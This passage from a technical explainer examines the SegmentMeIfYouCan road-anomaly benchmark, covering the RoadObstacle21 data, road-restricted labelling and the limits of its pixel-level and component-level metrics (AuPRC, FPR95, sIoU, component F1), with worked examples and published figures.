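| Gravel road | 33 |
| Grey asphalt in a village and a forest | 66 |
| Motorway with a side railing | 30 |
| Wet road reflecting the sun | 72 |
| Brick road | 39 |

The seven groups add up to all 327 images in the main set, so it has no night images. The overview table in the same paper still lists "night" as a condition in RoadObstacle21. The night scenes are in an extra set of 85 images, which also includes pictures taken in snowstorms. Chan and colleagues left this set out of their main experiments because its images differ so much from the training photographs. The table also lists "snow", which is correct for the main set only in that snow lies around the cracked road.

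Lis and colleagues had taken 55 of their Road Obstacles images during a snowfall. If all 55 went into the extra set, the set's other 30 images are night scenes.

Falling snow makes the task far harder because flakes can cause false alarms and water drops on the lens can hide part of the image. When given the true road area, the erasing method's average precision fell from 85.4% on the daylight images to 54.6% on the snowfall images. A rival network, trained on street scenes with foreign objects pasted in, dropped from 70.8% to 0.7%. The main score does not cover the "night" and "snow" conditions listed in the overview table.

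The number of scenes is also uncertain. The overview table lists eight, compared with 13 for Lost and Found, while the appendix has seven groups plus night and snowstorm, and *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* counts 12 combinations of road, light and weather. RoadObstacle21's gravel, brick and wet asphalt in low sun nevertheless differ more from one another, and from Cityscapes, than the streets in Lost and Found do. But the dataset repeats its roads, and 22% of the images show wet roads reflecting the sun, so a method that mistakes glare for an object can make the same error dozens of times.

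### What the restriction achieves

Reviewers can agree on the labels more easily because unclear classes such as rickshaws and caravans no longer matter. They can still disagree about the outline of an object or the edge of the road, but they don't need a definition of every class in the picture.

Unusual objects beside the road, such as parasols and street lamps, are all void, so labellers don't have to judge each one. This also saves work, because they outline only the road and the objects on it.

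Lis and colleagues give a practical argument for the same restriction. A self-driving car detects the road first and plans paths only within the drivable area, so objects elsewhere are irrelevant. A segmentation network finds the road and the familiar road users, and the obstacle detector then searches the apparently free road for anything the network missed.

Lost and Found follows the same principle but scores much less road. Obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels in both datasets, but labelled free road covers only 15.31% in Lost and Found, against 39.08% in RoadObstacle21. Part of the difference may come from the cameras and streets, but part comes from how the outlines were drawn. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, the labelled free space in Lost and Found is a four-sided shape that starts at the tip of the emblem on the car's bonnet and doesn't follow the actual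 drivable area. False alarms on any real road outside that shape don't affect the score.

The outlines in RoadObstacle21 are not exact either, and Lis and colleagues call those in their part of the data approximate. But the larger scored area tests more of the drivable surface. It also makes high precision harder to reach, because obstacles make up about 0.3% of the scored pixels in RoadObstacle21, compared with 0.8% in Lost and Found. The same score is therefore a better result on RoadObstacle21.

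### What the scores leave out

False alarms beside the road can be very common, and excluding them can change which method scores best. Lis and colleagues worked with the Fishyscapes organisers to rescore methods on the benchmark's hidden Lost and Found images, counting only the drivable area. On whole images, the feature-based method from the Fishyscapes paper had scored 4.3% and Dirichlet DeepLab 34.3%. On the road alone, two versions of the feature-based method scored 55.8% and 71.7%, and Dirichlet DeepLab scored 59.9%.

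Most of the feature-based method's false alarms must have been off the road. The higher figure is relevant if a car only needs to know whether its lane is clear, but 4.3% is a better measure if it also has to watch the sidewalk. The obstacle track would not reveal those off-road false alarms.

Scoring only the drivable area can also hide how poorly a method performs in a new country. Laskar (2025) trained methods on Cityscapes and tested them on ISSU, a newer driving dataset. Changing datasets had a smaller effect when only the road and the anomalies were scored, because roads look similar across datasets.

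RoadObstacle21 avoids some of this by including unfamiliar road surfaces. On the 105 daylight images taken from Road Obstacles, the two versions of the feature-based method scored 2.3% and 1.0%, even though scoring there was also limited to the road. The method had coped with the ordinary streets of Lost and Found but not with these surfaces. The track is therefore a demanding test of unusual roads, but it does not test how methods handle unusual surroundings.

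A deployed system also has to find the road. In the benchmark, the labelled road determines which pixels are scored, but participants don't receive its outlines for the test images, so a method that needs them has to estimate them. Lis and colleagues measured how much this estimate hurts performance by running their method once with the true road area and once with the area that a segmentation network found. The table gives the false-alarm rate when the method has found 95% of the obstacle pixels, as in Fishyscapes.

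| Test images | Average precision, true road | Average precision, estimated road | False-alarm rate, true road | False-alarm rate, estimated road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road Obstacles, daylight | 85.4% | 84.7% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 88.7% | 87.0% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, test | 91.3% | 84.8% | 1.0% | 99.1% |

Using the road estimate does little harm to the results on the daylight images and the validation set. On the test set, it raises the false-alarm rate from 1.0% to 99.1% because the network found only part of the road. The method multiplies its scores by the road estimate, so an obstacle outside the estimated area gets a score of zero. In one example, the network classed an obstacle near a vehicle's shadow as background. Once more than 5% of the obstacle pixels have a score of zero, the method can find 95% of them only by lowering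 its threshold to zero, and it then flags nearly everything.

Chan and colleagues report a similar pattern for this method on 30 labelled images they published for participants to check their software. Its average precision is 90.4%, but its false-alarm rate is 98.9%, probably for the same reason.

Lis and colleagues consider this type of error safe because the car drives only where it has found road and so never reaches the missed object. This holds as long as the rest of the car's software treats everything outside the estimated road as impassable. The opposite error, mistaking a strip of grass for road, is more dangerous because the car may drive there, but the benchmark treats any object on the grass as void. The track therefore penalises a method when its road estimate is too small and cuts off an obstacle, but not when the estimate is too large.

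The track also has no objects at the edge of the road. Chan and colleagues placed every object where road pixels surround it in the image, which is different from being surrounded by road on the ground. This rules out cases such as a crate on the verge that hides some of the road behind it, or a tall box close to the camera that rises above the far end of the road.

A dataset built from existing footage has no such control. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) describes a test set made from the driving dataset ApolloScape, in which some labelled obstacles stood off the road but overlapped road pixels. The researchers kept only obstacles whose centre fell on the road. This excludes the crate on the verge, but it would also exclude a fallen branch that lies mostly on the verge and reaches into the lane, where a car could hit it. RoadObstacle21 contains neither case, so its scores don't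 show how a method deals with them.

The same applies to objects about to enter the road. A ball rolling out between parked cars is void until road surrounds it, and by then there may be little time to brake. The track couldn't reward an earlier warning anyway, because it scores each image separately and the researchers put the obstacles in place themselves. Lost and Found, by contrast, includes moving obstacles, according to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*.

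### Known objects on the road

Chan and colleagues present the track as covering "any object on the road, may it be known or unknown". The labelling rule covers both, but the test set contains only unknown objects, because the researchers chose every obstacle so that it would also count as an anomaly. A stuffed toy, a sleigh and a tree stump fit none of the Cityscapes classes, whereas a pedestrian, a cyclist or a stationary car would fit one. The paper mentions people in its data only when describing the anomaly track.

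A method that detects pedestrians and tree stumps on the road can therefore get the same score as one that detects only the stumps. The score shows how well a method detects unknown objects on the road, but not whether it finds everything a car could hit.

Selecting only objects that are also anomalies removes most of the advantage of not having to classify them. Chan and colleagues had to make the judgement about classes that the labelling rule avoids when they picked the objects, and they could leave out any that were unclear. The track doesn't include borderline cases like the rickshaw, which helped to motivate it.

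SegmentMeIfYouCan filtered children and bicycles out of Lost and Found because it applied anomaly methods unchanged, and these methods are designed to detect only objects that a network hasn't learned. The same reasoning may also explain why its own obstacle test set includes only unknown objects, a choice that also made results on the two sets comparable.

Lis and colleagues give a related reason: the segmentation network already accounts for standard classes such as cars and pedestrians, so an obstacle detector only has to find what remains.

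This division of labour works as long as the network recognises the familiar objects. Recognition is least certain for those in unfamiliar positions, such as a person lying on the road, an overturned car or a bicycle on its side, because the training images show few like them. An anomaly method may also miss these objects if they still resemble a known class. They are obstacles under the labelling rule, and a car has to avoid them, but the obstacle track doesn't test whether any method finds them.

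Chan and colleagues could have included known objects without being unfair to the anomaly methods. Every method in their first comparison builds on a segmentation network, so a participant could have flagged a road pixel whenever the network labelled it a person or vehicle, or whenever its anomaly score was high. Reporting results separately for known and unknown objects, as the anomaly track does for each type of object, would then have shown which part of the system failed.

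More recent methods make the omission more noticeable because some of them no longer rely on a list of known classes. Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, use a general-purpose network to divide the image into segments and discard low-quality segments and those outside the region of interest. They then compare each remaining segment $x$ with examples of free road and examples of obstacles:

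$$LR(x) = \frac{p_{\text{obstacle}}(x)}{p_{\text{free}}(x)}$$

The numerator measures how well the segment fits the obstacle examples, and the denominator measures how well it fits the free road examples. If the ratio is above 1, the segment resembles an obstacle more than road. The method uses 10,000 examples of each, from a test vehicle in city and motorway traffic. Comparing obstacles with road is close to the task as Chan and colleagues define it, since a pedestrian could count as an obstacle just as a tree stump does. Shoeb and colleagues tested the method on the obstacle track, but those results can't show whether it detects pedestrians.

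## Pixel-level scores and the choice of threshold

A score map needs a threshold to separate an anomaly from the rest of the street, and every pixel whose score reaches the threshold is flagged. A low threshold finds more of the anomaly but also flags more ordinary pixels. Chan and colleagues therefore grade score maps mainly with two measures that need no threshold chosen in advance, both already used in Fishyscapes. The main one is the area under the precision-recall curve (AuPRC), also called average precision. The other is the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95). A third measure is the best pixel-level F1, and the threshold that achieves it is the benchmark's default.

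### How the measures work

The same formulas apply in both tracks, with obstacles taking the place of anomalies in the second. For a threshold $\delta$, let $TP$ be the number of anomaly pixels that a method flags, $FP$ the number of normal pixels that it flags, and $A$ and $N$ the total numbers of anomaly and normal pixels. Then

$$\text{precision}(\delta) = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall}(\delta) = \frac{TP}{A}$$

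$$\text{AuPRC} = \int_0^1 \text{precision} \; d(\text{recall})$$

$$\text{FPR95} = \frac{FP(\delta')}{N} \quad \text{where } \text{recall}(\delta') = 0.95$$

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1(\delta) = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Take ten pixels, four of them anomalous, and sort them from the highest score to the lowest. Suppose the anomalous ones come first, second, fourth and seventh. Lowering the threshold step by step gives these values each time it reaches another anomaly pixel:

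| Pixels flagged | Anomaly pixels found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 100% | 73% |

The average precision is the mean of the four precision values, 83%. With only four anomaly pixels, 95% recall requires finding all of them. The threshold that does this also flags three of the six normal pixels, so FPR95 is 50%. The best F1 is 75%, at the threshold that flags four pixels.

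Void pixels belong to neither $A$ nor $N$, so ten of them at the top of the ranking would change nothing in the table.

Chan and colleagues define precision and recall over the pixels of all test images together, so the same threshold applies to every image. Suppose there are two images of equal size, each with an anomaly that covers a tenth of it. In the first, the anomaly scores 0.9 and everything else 0.5. In the second, the anomaly scores 0.4 and everything else 0.1. Evaluated separately, each image has an average precision of 100%. When the pixels are pooled, any threshold low enough to catch the second anomaly also flags the entire first image, and the average precision is 59%. This penalty is reasonable because the right threshold for each frame isn't available while a car is driving.

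The evaluation software is public in SegmentMeIfYouCan's GitHub repository, so researchers can run it on any dataset whose labels they have.

### Why scores differ between the tracks

A method that assigns scores at random has the same expected precision at every threshold, equal to the share of anomaly pixels among the scored pixels. Its AuPRC therefore equals that share. This is 13.83 / (13.83 + 82.17), or 14.4%, in the anomaly track and 0.12 / (0.12 + 39.08), or about 0.3%, in the obstacle track.

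Maximum softmax, the simplest method Chan and colleagues tested, scores each pixel as 1 minus the network's largest softmax probability. The table compares its AuPRC with chance on the two new test sets and on two of the three older sets they used, Fishyscapes Lost and Found and their filtered version of Lost and Found. The multiples are approximate because the published pixel shares are rounded.

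| Test set | AuPRC at chance | AuPRC of maximum softmax | Multiple of chance | Highest possible multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 14.4% | 28.0% | 2 | 7 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.3% | 15.7% | 50 | 330 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 0.3% | 5.6% | 20 | 350 |
| Lost and Found, filtered test set | 0.8% | 30.1% | 39 | 130 |

Maximum softmax has a higher AuPRC in the anomaly track, but its AuPRC is a far larger multiple of chance in the obstacle track. Neither measure compares the tracks fairly, because AuPRC alone doesn't correct for chance, and even a perfect method can't exceed seven times chance in the anomaly track. Measured by how much of the distance between chance and 100% it covers, maximum softmax does almost equally well in both, with about 16% in the anomaly track and 15% in the obstacle track.

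The three calculations are all reasonable but give different answers. AuPRC is suitable for comparing methods within a track, but a difference in AuPRC between tracks doesn't show that one track is harder. The same applies to the separate results for animals, vehicles and other objects, because the share of anomaly pixels can also differ between those groups of images.

Random scores give an FPR95 of 95% in both tracks, however rare the anomalies are, but the two tracks' values are still hard to compare because their normal pixels differ. In the anomaly track, these include buildings, trees and sky from all over the world, while in the obstacle track they are only road. Maximum softmax has an FPR95 of 72.0% in the anomaly track and 16.6% in the obstacle track, so it does better there by this metric but better in the anomaly track by AuPRC.

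The same false-alarm rate also has very different consequences in the two tracks. If $\pi$ is the share of anomaly pixels and $f$ is the FPR95, precision at 95% recall is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + f\,(1 - \pi)}$$

Maximized entropy retrains a segmentation network with outlier data to make its softmax shares as even as possible on unfamiliar objects. Its FPR95 is 15.0% in the anomaly track and 0.8% in the obstacle track. Despite the lower FPR95 in the obstacle track, the formula gives a precision of only 27% there, compared with about 52% in the anomaly track.

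In an average obstacle image, the method would correctly flag about 2,400 obstacle pixels and wrongly flag about 6,500 road pixels. At an FPR95 of 15.0%, precision in the obstacle track would be 2%.

FPR95 is a single point on the ROC curve, so it shares the weakness that led Fishyscapes to drop that curve. It is still useful for safety because it measures the false positive rate when a method finds 95% of anomalous pixels. In the obstacle track, differences of a few tenths of a percentage point matter, though a reader used to ordinary error rates could easily dismiss them.

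### When FPR95 breaks down

FPR95 depends on the anomaly pixels that a method finds hardest to detect, however well it handles the rest.

The erasing method of Lis and colleagues, which the benchmark lists as "road inpainting", is an extreme case. On the 30 labelled obstacle images, its AuPRC of 90.4% is the second best of the eleven methods tested, but its FPR95 of 98.9% is the worst. Chan and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The probable cause is again that the method gives a score of zero to obstacles outside its estimate of the road.

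The two figures are compatible with this explanation. Suppose a share $m$ of the obstacle pixels has a score of zero. The method can find them only by flagging almost every pixel, which lowers precision to about chance. Even if every other obstacle pixel ranked above all the road pixels, AuPRC could not be much higher than $1 - m$. An AuPRC of 90.4% is therefore possible only if $m$ is at most about 10%, while FPR95 rises to nearly 100% once $m$ exceeds 5%. A share between 5% and about 10% would produce a very good AuPRC and a useless FPR95.

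An experiment in which Lis and colleagues changed or removed parts of their method also supports this explanation. On the hidden Fishyscapes test images, all seven versions that used the estimated road area, including one without any repainting, had an FPR95 between 82.8% and 99.9%, while the full method with the true road area had 1.0%. Applying this explanation to the benchmark's 30 images is still conjecture. The explanation is also incomplete, because a threshold of zero should flag every pixel and give exactly 100%.

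On the 327 test images, the same method has an AuPRC of 52.6% and an FPR95 of 47.1%. Its AuPRC is much worse than on the 30 images but its FPR95 is much better, so anyone who looked only at FPR95 would conclude that the method performed better on the harder test set.

This depends partly on how a method fills in its score map. A participant could replace the zeros outside the estimated road with small positive numbers from another method, all lower than any score on the road. The detections on the road would stay the same at any threshold above these numbers, but FPR95 could fall considerably, because the overlooked obstacles would no longer be tied with every other pixel outside the estimate. A high FPR95 can therefore mean that a method confuses roads with obstacles, or only that it gives the same score to all the pixels it has ruled out. AuPRC is less sensitive to this, which is a good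 reason to make it the main measure.

### A threshold taken from the test labels

Some of the benchmark's scores need a mask, in which each pixel is either flagged or not. By default, the benchmark makes this mask itself from the participant's score map. It uses the threshold that gives the highest pixel-level F1 on the test set:

$$\delta^* = \underset{\delta}{\arg\max}\; F_1(\delta)$$

In the ten-pixel example, this threshold flags four pixels. Calculating it requires the correct labels, which the organisers have but participants don't.

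The rule treats methods alike even though their scores are on different scales. With 19 classes, the maximum softmax score can't exceed 0.95, while softmax entropy, which maximized entropy uses, can reach 2.94. The feature-based method from Fishyscapes outputs a negative log-likelihood, which has no upper limit. A common threshold such as 0.5 would be strict for one method and meaningless for another. With $\delta^*$, each method gets its own best threshold, so participants can't gain an advantage by guessing thresholds well.

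The scale of the scores doesn't affect AuPRC, FPR95 or the best F1 either, because all three depend only on how the scores rank the pixels. Squaring every softmax score would leave all three metrics unchanged.

A deployed system could not choose its threshold this way, because it would need to know where the obstacles are in the images it is about to analyse. A manufacturer has to fix the threshold using earlier images and then use it on other roads and in other weather. The best F1 is therefore an upper limit on the F1 a method can reach with any single threshold on this test set, and a threshold chosen beforehand will usually do worse.

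Chan and colleagues don't measure how much worse, but their figures suggest the difference could be large. Maximum softmax has a best F1 of 53.7% on the 30 labelled obstacle images and 22.5% on the test set. This shows how little the small set has in common with the large one, though it doesn't show that the best threshold is different. Chan and colleagues advise against tuning methods on the labelled images of either track, because these contain too few road surfaces and types of object.

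Maximising F1 also involves a choice about which errors matter. Written in pixel counts, with $FN$ for the anomaly pixels that a method misses, the formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

so a missed pixel and a false alarm have the same weight. For a car, overlooking part of an obstacle may be far worse than flagging a patch of asphalt, although frequent braking for no reason is dangerous too.

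FPR95 sets a stricter standard for misses than F1 does, which leads to a different threshold. In the obstacle track, Maximized entropy has a best F1 of 79.6%, but at 95% recall its precision is about 27% and its F1 about 42%. The default threshold must therefore miss more than 5% of the obstacle pixels. The best F1 and the FPR95 of 0.8% describe the method at different thresholds, and a car can use only one at a time.

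Chan and colleagues encourage participants to submit their own masks, made with more elaborate image processing, instead of accepting the default. For example, a participant could use a lower threshold for distant parts of the road, or keep a group of flagged pixels only if its outline resembles an object. Such a mask can be better than any that a single threshold produces.

It also tests something closer to real use, because participants must choose their rule without the test labels. But they compete with entries whose thresholds were fitted to those labels. The default is hard to beat with a simple threshold, since it is close to the best choice for most methods even on component-level scores. A participant who chooses a rule without the labels may therefore score lower than one who leaves the choice to the organisers.

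### The weight of large objects

All three measures count pixels, so an object's weight in the score is proportional to the area it covers in the image. Suppose a test set contains a cow of 400,000 pixels close to the camera and a hundred smaller objects of 1,000 pixels each. A method that finds only the cow finds 80% of the anomaly pixels but about 1% of the objects.

The actual range of sizes in the anomaly track is even wider. The largest component has 883,319 pixels and counts as much as 7,240 components of the smallest size. It accounts for 3% to 7% of the anomaly pixels in the test set, depending on how many images have the larger format.

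The imbalance is also severe in the obstacle track, despite its smaller objects. Its 327 images contain about 814,000 obstacle pixels, and the largest component has 77,435 pixels, or 9.5% of the total. A method that misses this obstacle can't reach 95% recall until its threshold is low enough to include it, so one object out of 388 can determine the method's FPR95. If the missed obstacles had 200 pixels each, it would take more than 200 of them to have the same effect.

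A method can have an excellent pixel score and still miss many obstacles. On the 30 labelled images, road inpainting reaches an AuPRC of 90.4%, but at the default threshold it misses 17 of the 45 obstacles even by the most lenient of the benchmark's object-level criteria. Chan and colleagues sorted the components of both test sets by size and found that the small ones were the most likely to have no flagged pixels at all.

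## Component-level scores

The benchmark's component-level scores give every connected region the same weight, whether it covers 18 pixels or 800,000. Chan and colleagues added them because a car has to detect every anomaly in front of it, however small. The scores need only a mask, so unlike the Stixel-based measure in Lost and Found, they work for any method that produces a score map.

### From score map to F1

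The default calculation has eight steps:

1. Flag every pixel whose score reaches the threshold $\delta$, by default the one with the best pixel-level F1.
2. Group the flagged pixels into predicted components. Pixels that touch at a side or a corner belong together.
3. Delete predicted components smaller than 500 pixels in the anomaly track or 50 pixels in the obstacle track.
4. For each true component, compute the adjusted intersection over union (sIoU), which measures how well the predictions cover it.
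5. For each predicted component, compute the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its pixels that lie on a true anomaly.
6. Choose a matching threshold $\tau$. A true component counts as a hit if its sIoU is above $\tau$ and as a miss otherwise. A predicted component counts as a false alarm if its PPV is $\tau$ or lower.
7. Compute F1 from the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms.
8. Repeat steps 6 and 7 for $\tau$ = 0.25, 0.30 and so on up to 0.75, and average the 11 results.

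This average, called the mean component F1, is the main component-level score in both tracks. The threshold $\delta$ determines which pixels a method flags, and $\tau$ determines how closely the flagged regions must match the true ones.

The usual measure of overlap is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that the prediction and the object share, divided by the number that either of them covers. Let $k$ be a true component and $P(k)$ all the predicted components that touch it, taken together. Let $A(k)$ be the pixels of all the other true components. Then

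$$\text{IoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap P(k)|}{|k \cup P(k)|}, \qquad \text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap P(k)|}{|(k \cup P(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

The vertical bars denote the number of pixels in a set, and the backslash denotes removing a set of pixels. The two measures differ only in that sIoU ignores predicted pixels that lie on another true component.

For a predicted component $p$, let $T(p)$ be all the true components that it touches. With $TP$, $FN$ and $FP$ now counting hits, misses and false alarms instead of pixels, the other two formulas are

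$$\text{PPV}(p) = \frac{|p \cap T(p)|}{|p|}, \qquad F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP}$$

Chan and colleagues restrict the obstacle track to the road, so the evaluation must discard void pixels before computing any overlap. These formulas don't include that step.

### A worked example

Suppose two 400-pixel objects lie close together on the road, and a method covers both with a single predicted component of 1,000 pixels, 200 of which are ordinary road.

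For each object, the prediction and the object share 400 pixels and together cover 1,000, so the IoU is 0.40. The sIoU excludes the other object's 400 pixels from the denominator, giving 400 / 600, or 0.67. The PPV is 800 / 1,000, or 0.80. At $\tau$ = 0.5, both objects are hits, there is no false alarm, and F1 is 100%. With ordinary IoU, both objects would be misses and F1 would be zero.

The sIoU of 0.67 exceeds nine of the 11 matching thresholds, and the PPV of 0.80 exceeds all of them. F1 is therefore 100% at nine thresholds and zero at the other two, so its mean is 82%. With ordinary IoU the mean would be 27%, because 0.40 exceeds only the three lowest thresholds. A tighter outline would help little, since a single prediction that covers two objects of equal size can't have an IoU above 0.5 with either.

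### Where the adjusted overlap comes from

The adjustment predates the benchmark. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, wanted to estimate how reliable each segment in a network's output is without labels. They trained simple statistical models to predict a segment's overlap with the ground truth from features such as its size and the network's uncertainty inside it.

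Ordinary IoU was a poor target for Rottmann and colleagues because it can give a correct segment a low score when the prediction is split. In one of their street scenes, a traffic light divides the predicted vegetation into a large and a small part. Both are correct, but the small part has a very low IoU because most of the true vegetation lies in the large one. They therefore stopped counting true pixels against a segment if other predicted segments of the same class cover them. If two predictions of 900 and 100 pixels exactly fill an object of 1,000 pixels, their ordinary IoUs are 0.90 and 0.10, but both have an adjusted IoU of 1. The adjusted IoU is never lower than the ordinary one, and the two are zero in the same cases.

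The benchmark computes this measure for true components instead of predicted ones, and it removes other true objects from the denominator instead of other predictions. It needs no special rule for a divided prediction, because $P(k)$ already joins all the pieces that touch the object.

Rottmann and colleagues also considered dividing the overlap by the segment's size, a measure called PPV in the benchmark. They advised against using it alone, because a segment that lies entirely inside an object gets the highest value no matter how little of the object it covers. In line with this advice, the benchmark uses PPV only to identify false alarms and uses sIoU to identify misses.

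Later papers have not always copied the sIoU formula correctly. The supplement to *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, by Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, has an intersection sign in the denominator where the union sign belongs. Taken literally, that version gives a perfect score to every object that a prediction overlaps by even one pixel.

### Recomputing a published score

Chan and colleagues publish the counts for three of the 11 matching thresholds, so anyone can check these F1 values. Maximized entropy misses 177 of the 388 obstacles at $\tau$ = 0.5 and raises 158 false alarms. It therefore has 211 hits, and

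$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 211}{2 \cdot 211 + 177 + 158} = \frac{422}{757} = 55.7\%$$

which is the published figure. The other two thresholds also give the published values:

| Matching threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 252 | 136 | 151 | 63.7% |
| 0.50 | 211 | 177 | 158 | 55.7% |
| 0.75 | 141 | 247 | 174 | 40.1% |

The mean over all 11 thresholds is 54.2%. With a stricter threshold, the method loses 111 hits but adds only 23 false alarms. Most of the false alarms already fail at 0.25, so at least three quarters of their pixels lie on ordinary road. These are mistakes about where an obstacle is, and they count as false alarms at every $\tau$ in this range. Many of the lost hits are obstacles that the method found but outlined badly.

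The same check shows that the anomaly track uses 262 true components, not the 259 given in the appendix on object sizes. Maximized entropy has 115 misses and 421 false alarms on this track at $\tau$ = 0.5. With 262 components, these counts give the published F1 of 35.4%, while 259 would give 35.0%.

F1 counts hits and misses in ground-truth components, but false alarms in predicted components. The number of correct predicted components doesn't enter the formula, so one prediction that covers ten sheep can produce ten hits. If a model makes ten separate predictions inside one cow, they can produce only one hit.

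A predicted component can also be neither a success nor an error. If a method flags 80 pixels in the middle of a 400-pixel object and nothing else, the object's sIoU is 0.20, so it is a miss at every threshold. But the prediction's PPV is 1, so it is not a false alarm. If a 1,000-pixel prediction covers a single 400-pixel object, the sIoU and PPV are both 0.40, and at $\tau$ = 0.5 the method gets both a miss and a false alarm.

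The benchmark also publishes the mean sIoU over all true components and the mean PPV over all predicted ones. Either score can be misleading without the other. In the obstacle track, the feature-based method from Fishyscapes has a respectable mean sIoU of 35.6%, but it produces 11,037 false positives at $\tau$ = 0.5, and its mean component F1 is 2.4%. On the filtered Lost and Found test set, maximum softmax has almost the same mean PPV as maximized entropy (62.2% and 63.1%), but it misses far more of the objects, so its mean component F1 is 13.4%, compared with 55.0% for maximized entropy.

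Even among stronger methods, one with a higher mean sIoU can have a lower mean component F1. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reproduces the anomaly-track leaderboard of November 2023, on which EAM had a mean sIoU of 67.1% and ContMAV 54.6%. But ContMAV had a higher mean component F1, 63.6% against 60.9%, and a higher mean PPV, 61.9% against 53.8%.

### Why the benchmark scores regions and not instances

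Object-detection benchmarks usually require one prediction per object and lower the score if one prediction covers two objects or two predictions split one object. Chan and colleagues rejected this kind of scoring because, for a self-driving car, locating anomalous regions matters more than counting the objects in them.

"SegmentMeIfYouCan" illustrates the difference between IoU and sIoU with a real prediction that covers two neighbouring objects. The IoU is 68.2% for the first object and 21.7% for the second, while the sIoU is 87.0% and 68.4%. With IoU, the second object would be a miss at all 11 thresholds even though the method flagged it, whereas with sIoU it is a hit at nine of them.

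The other example shows two predictions on one object. The smaller one has an IoU of 3.4% and an adjusted value of 18.9%. These figures follow the older approach of Rottmann and colleagues, which scores each prediction separately. The benchmark would instead join both predictions and give the object a single sIoU.

Scoring instances would also have required new labels, because the masks in the anomaly track don't separate objects that touch. It would have excluded most of the methods that existed in 2021, because they produced score maps, which don't contain boundaries between objects.

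The argument is convincing for a car that only has to decide whether its lane is clear, but weaker for one that has to predict what happens next, because two dogs may run in different directions. *OoDIS*, which later added instance labels, argues that understanding how a scene changes requires telling objects apart.

Scoring regions means that several kinds of error cost a method little or nothing.

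In the worked example, the method merges two objects into one prediction and still gets a perfect score at $\tau$ = 0.5. This tolerance is limited because the road pixels included between the objects lower the sIoU of both. A merged prediction of $S$ pixels that covers both objects gives each an sIoU of $400 / (S - 400)$, so both become misses at $\tau$ = 0.5 once $S$ reaches 1,200.

Splitting a detection into fragments doesn't change its score. If a method covers part of a 400-pixel obstacle with four separate pieces of 70 pixels each, the sIoU is 280 / 400, or 0.70, the same as for one piece of 280 pixels, and all four pieces have a PPV of 1. Software that plans a path, however, might treat them as four small objects with gaps between them.

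Fragments lower the score when they lie on the road beside the object. Shoeb and colleagues found that applying a threshold to pixel scores often produces broken masks and many false positives, so their method accepts or rejects whole segments. Its mean component F1 in the obstacle track is 78.4%, compared with 57.4% for RbA, which scores pixels. RbA has the higher average precision, 95.1% against 92.0%, so the segment-based method does better only when the output is a mask.

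Objects that touch in the image form a single true component. If three touching sheep cover 1,000 pixels each, a method that finds only two of them gets an sIoU of 0.67 (2,000 of 3,000 pixels), which is a hit at nine thresholds. If the sheep stood slightly apart, the third would be a miss at every threshold. Conversely, a horse behind a lamp post can count twice, because the post can split it into two components.

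The component-level F1 counts each false alarm once, whatever its size. Suppose a method finds the only obstacle, which has 2,500 pixels, and also flags ten specks of road with 60 pixels each. Its F1 is 2 / (2 + 10), or 17%. Another method finds the same obstacle and flags one patch of road with 60,000 pixels. Its F1 is 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%, even though its pixel-level precision is only 4%, compared with 81% for the first method.

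Ten false specks could make a car react unnecessarily ten times, while a single large false patch could make the whole lane appear blocked. It isn't obvious which is worse, and F1 doesn't measure this difference in harm. Participants who submit their own masks could also raise their F1 by filling the space between neighbouring specks, which turns several false alarms into one.

### Object size still matters

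Chan and colleagues describe component-level scores as "insensitive to object sizes". *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) adopted them for its own anomaly task for a similar reason: pixel-level measures don't evaluate small anomalies properly. The scores do weight objects equally regardless of size, so a hit on a toy counts as much as a hit on a cow, but size still affects how hard it is to score a hit.

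An outline that is slightly too wide lowers the sIoU of a small object much more than that of a large one. If a prediction extends one pixel beyond a 7 × 7 pixel object on every side, it covers 81 pixels instead of 49, and the sIoU is 0.60. The object counts as a hit at eight of the 11 thresholds. The same error on a 46 × 46 pixel object, about the average size in the obstacle track, gives an sIoU of 0.92 and a hit at every threshold.

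A small object next to a large one is at a further disadvantage when one prediction covers both, because road pixels wrongly flagged around the large object count in full against the small one. If the prediction covers an object of 10,000 pixels, a neighbouring one of 100 pixels and 500 pixels of road, the large object has an sIoU of 10,000 / 10,500, or 0.95, but the small one has only 100 / 600, or 0.17. The small object is therefore missed at every threshold, even though the method flagged all of it.

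### The size filter

The filter deletes small predicted components to reduce false alarms. It is part of the default procedure, but participants who submit their own masks don't have to use it. Chan and colleagues recommend it to anyone without a better way to clean up the output.

It has a large effect in the obstacle track. The table shows false alarms at $\tau$ = 0.5 and the mean component F1. SynBoost, the only method in the table not mentioned earlier, compares each photograph with an artificial version generated from the class labels the network predicts, and also uses the network's uncertainty.

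| Method | False alarms with filter | False alarms without filter | Mean F1 with filter | Mean F1 without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 158 | 758 | 54.2% | 30.3% |
| SynBoost | 363 | 1,432 | 40.4% | 19.2% |
| Road inpainting | 586 | 4,789 | 40.2% | 9.3% |
| Maximum softmax | 1,503 | 9,624 | 6.9% | 1.4% |

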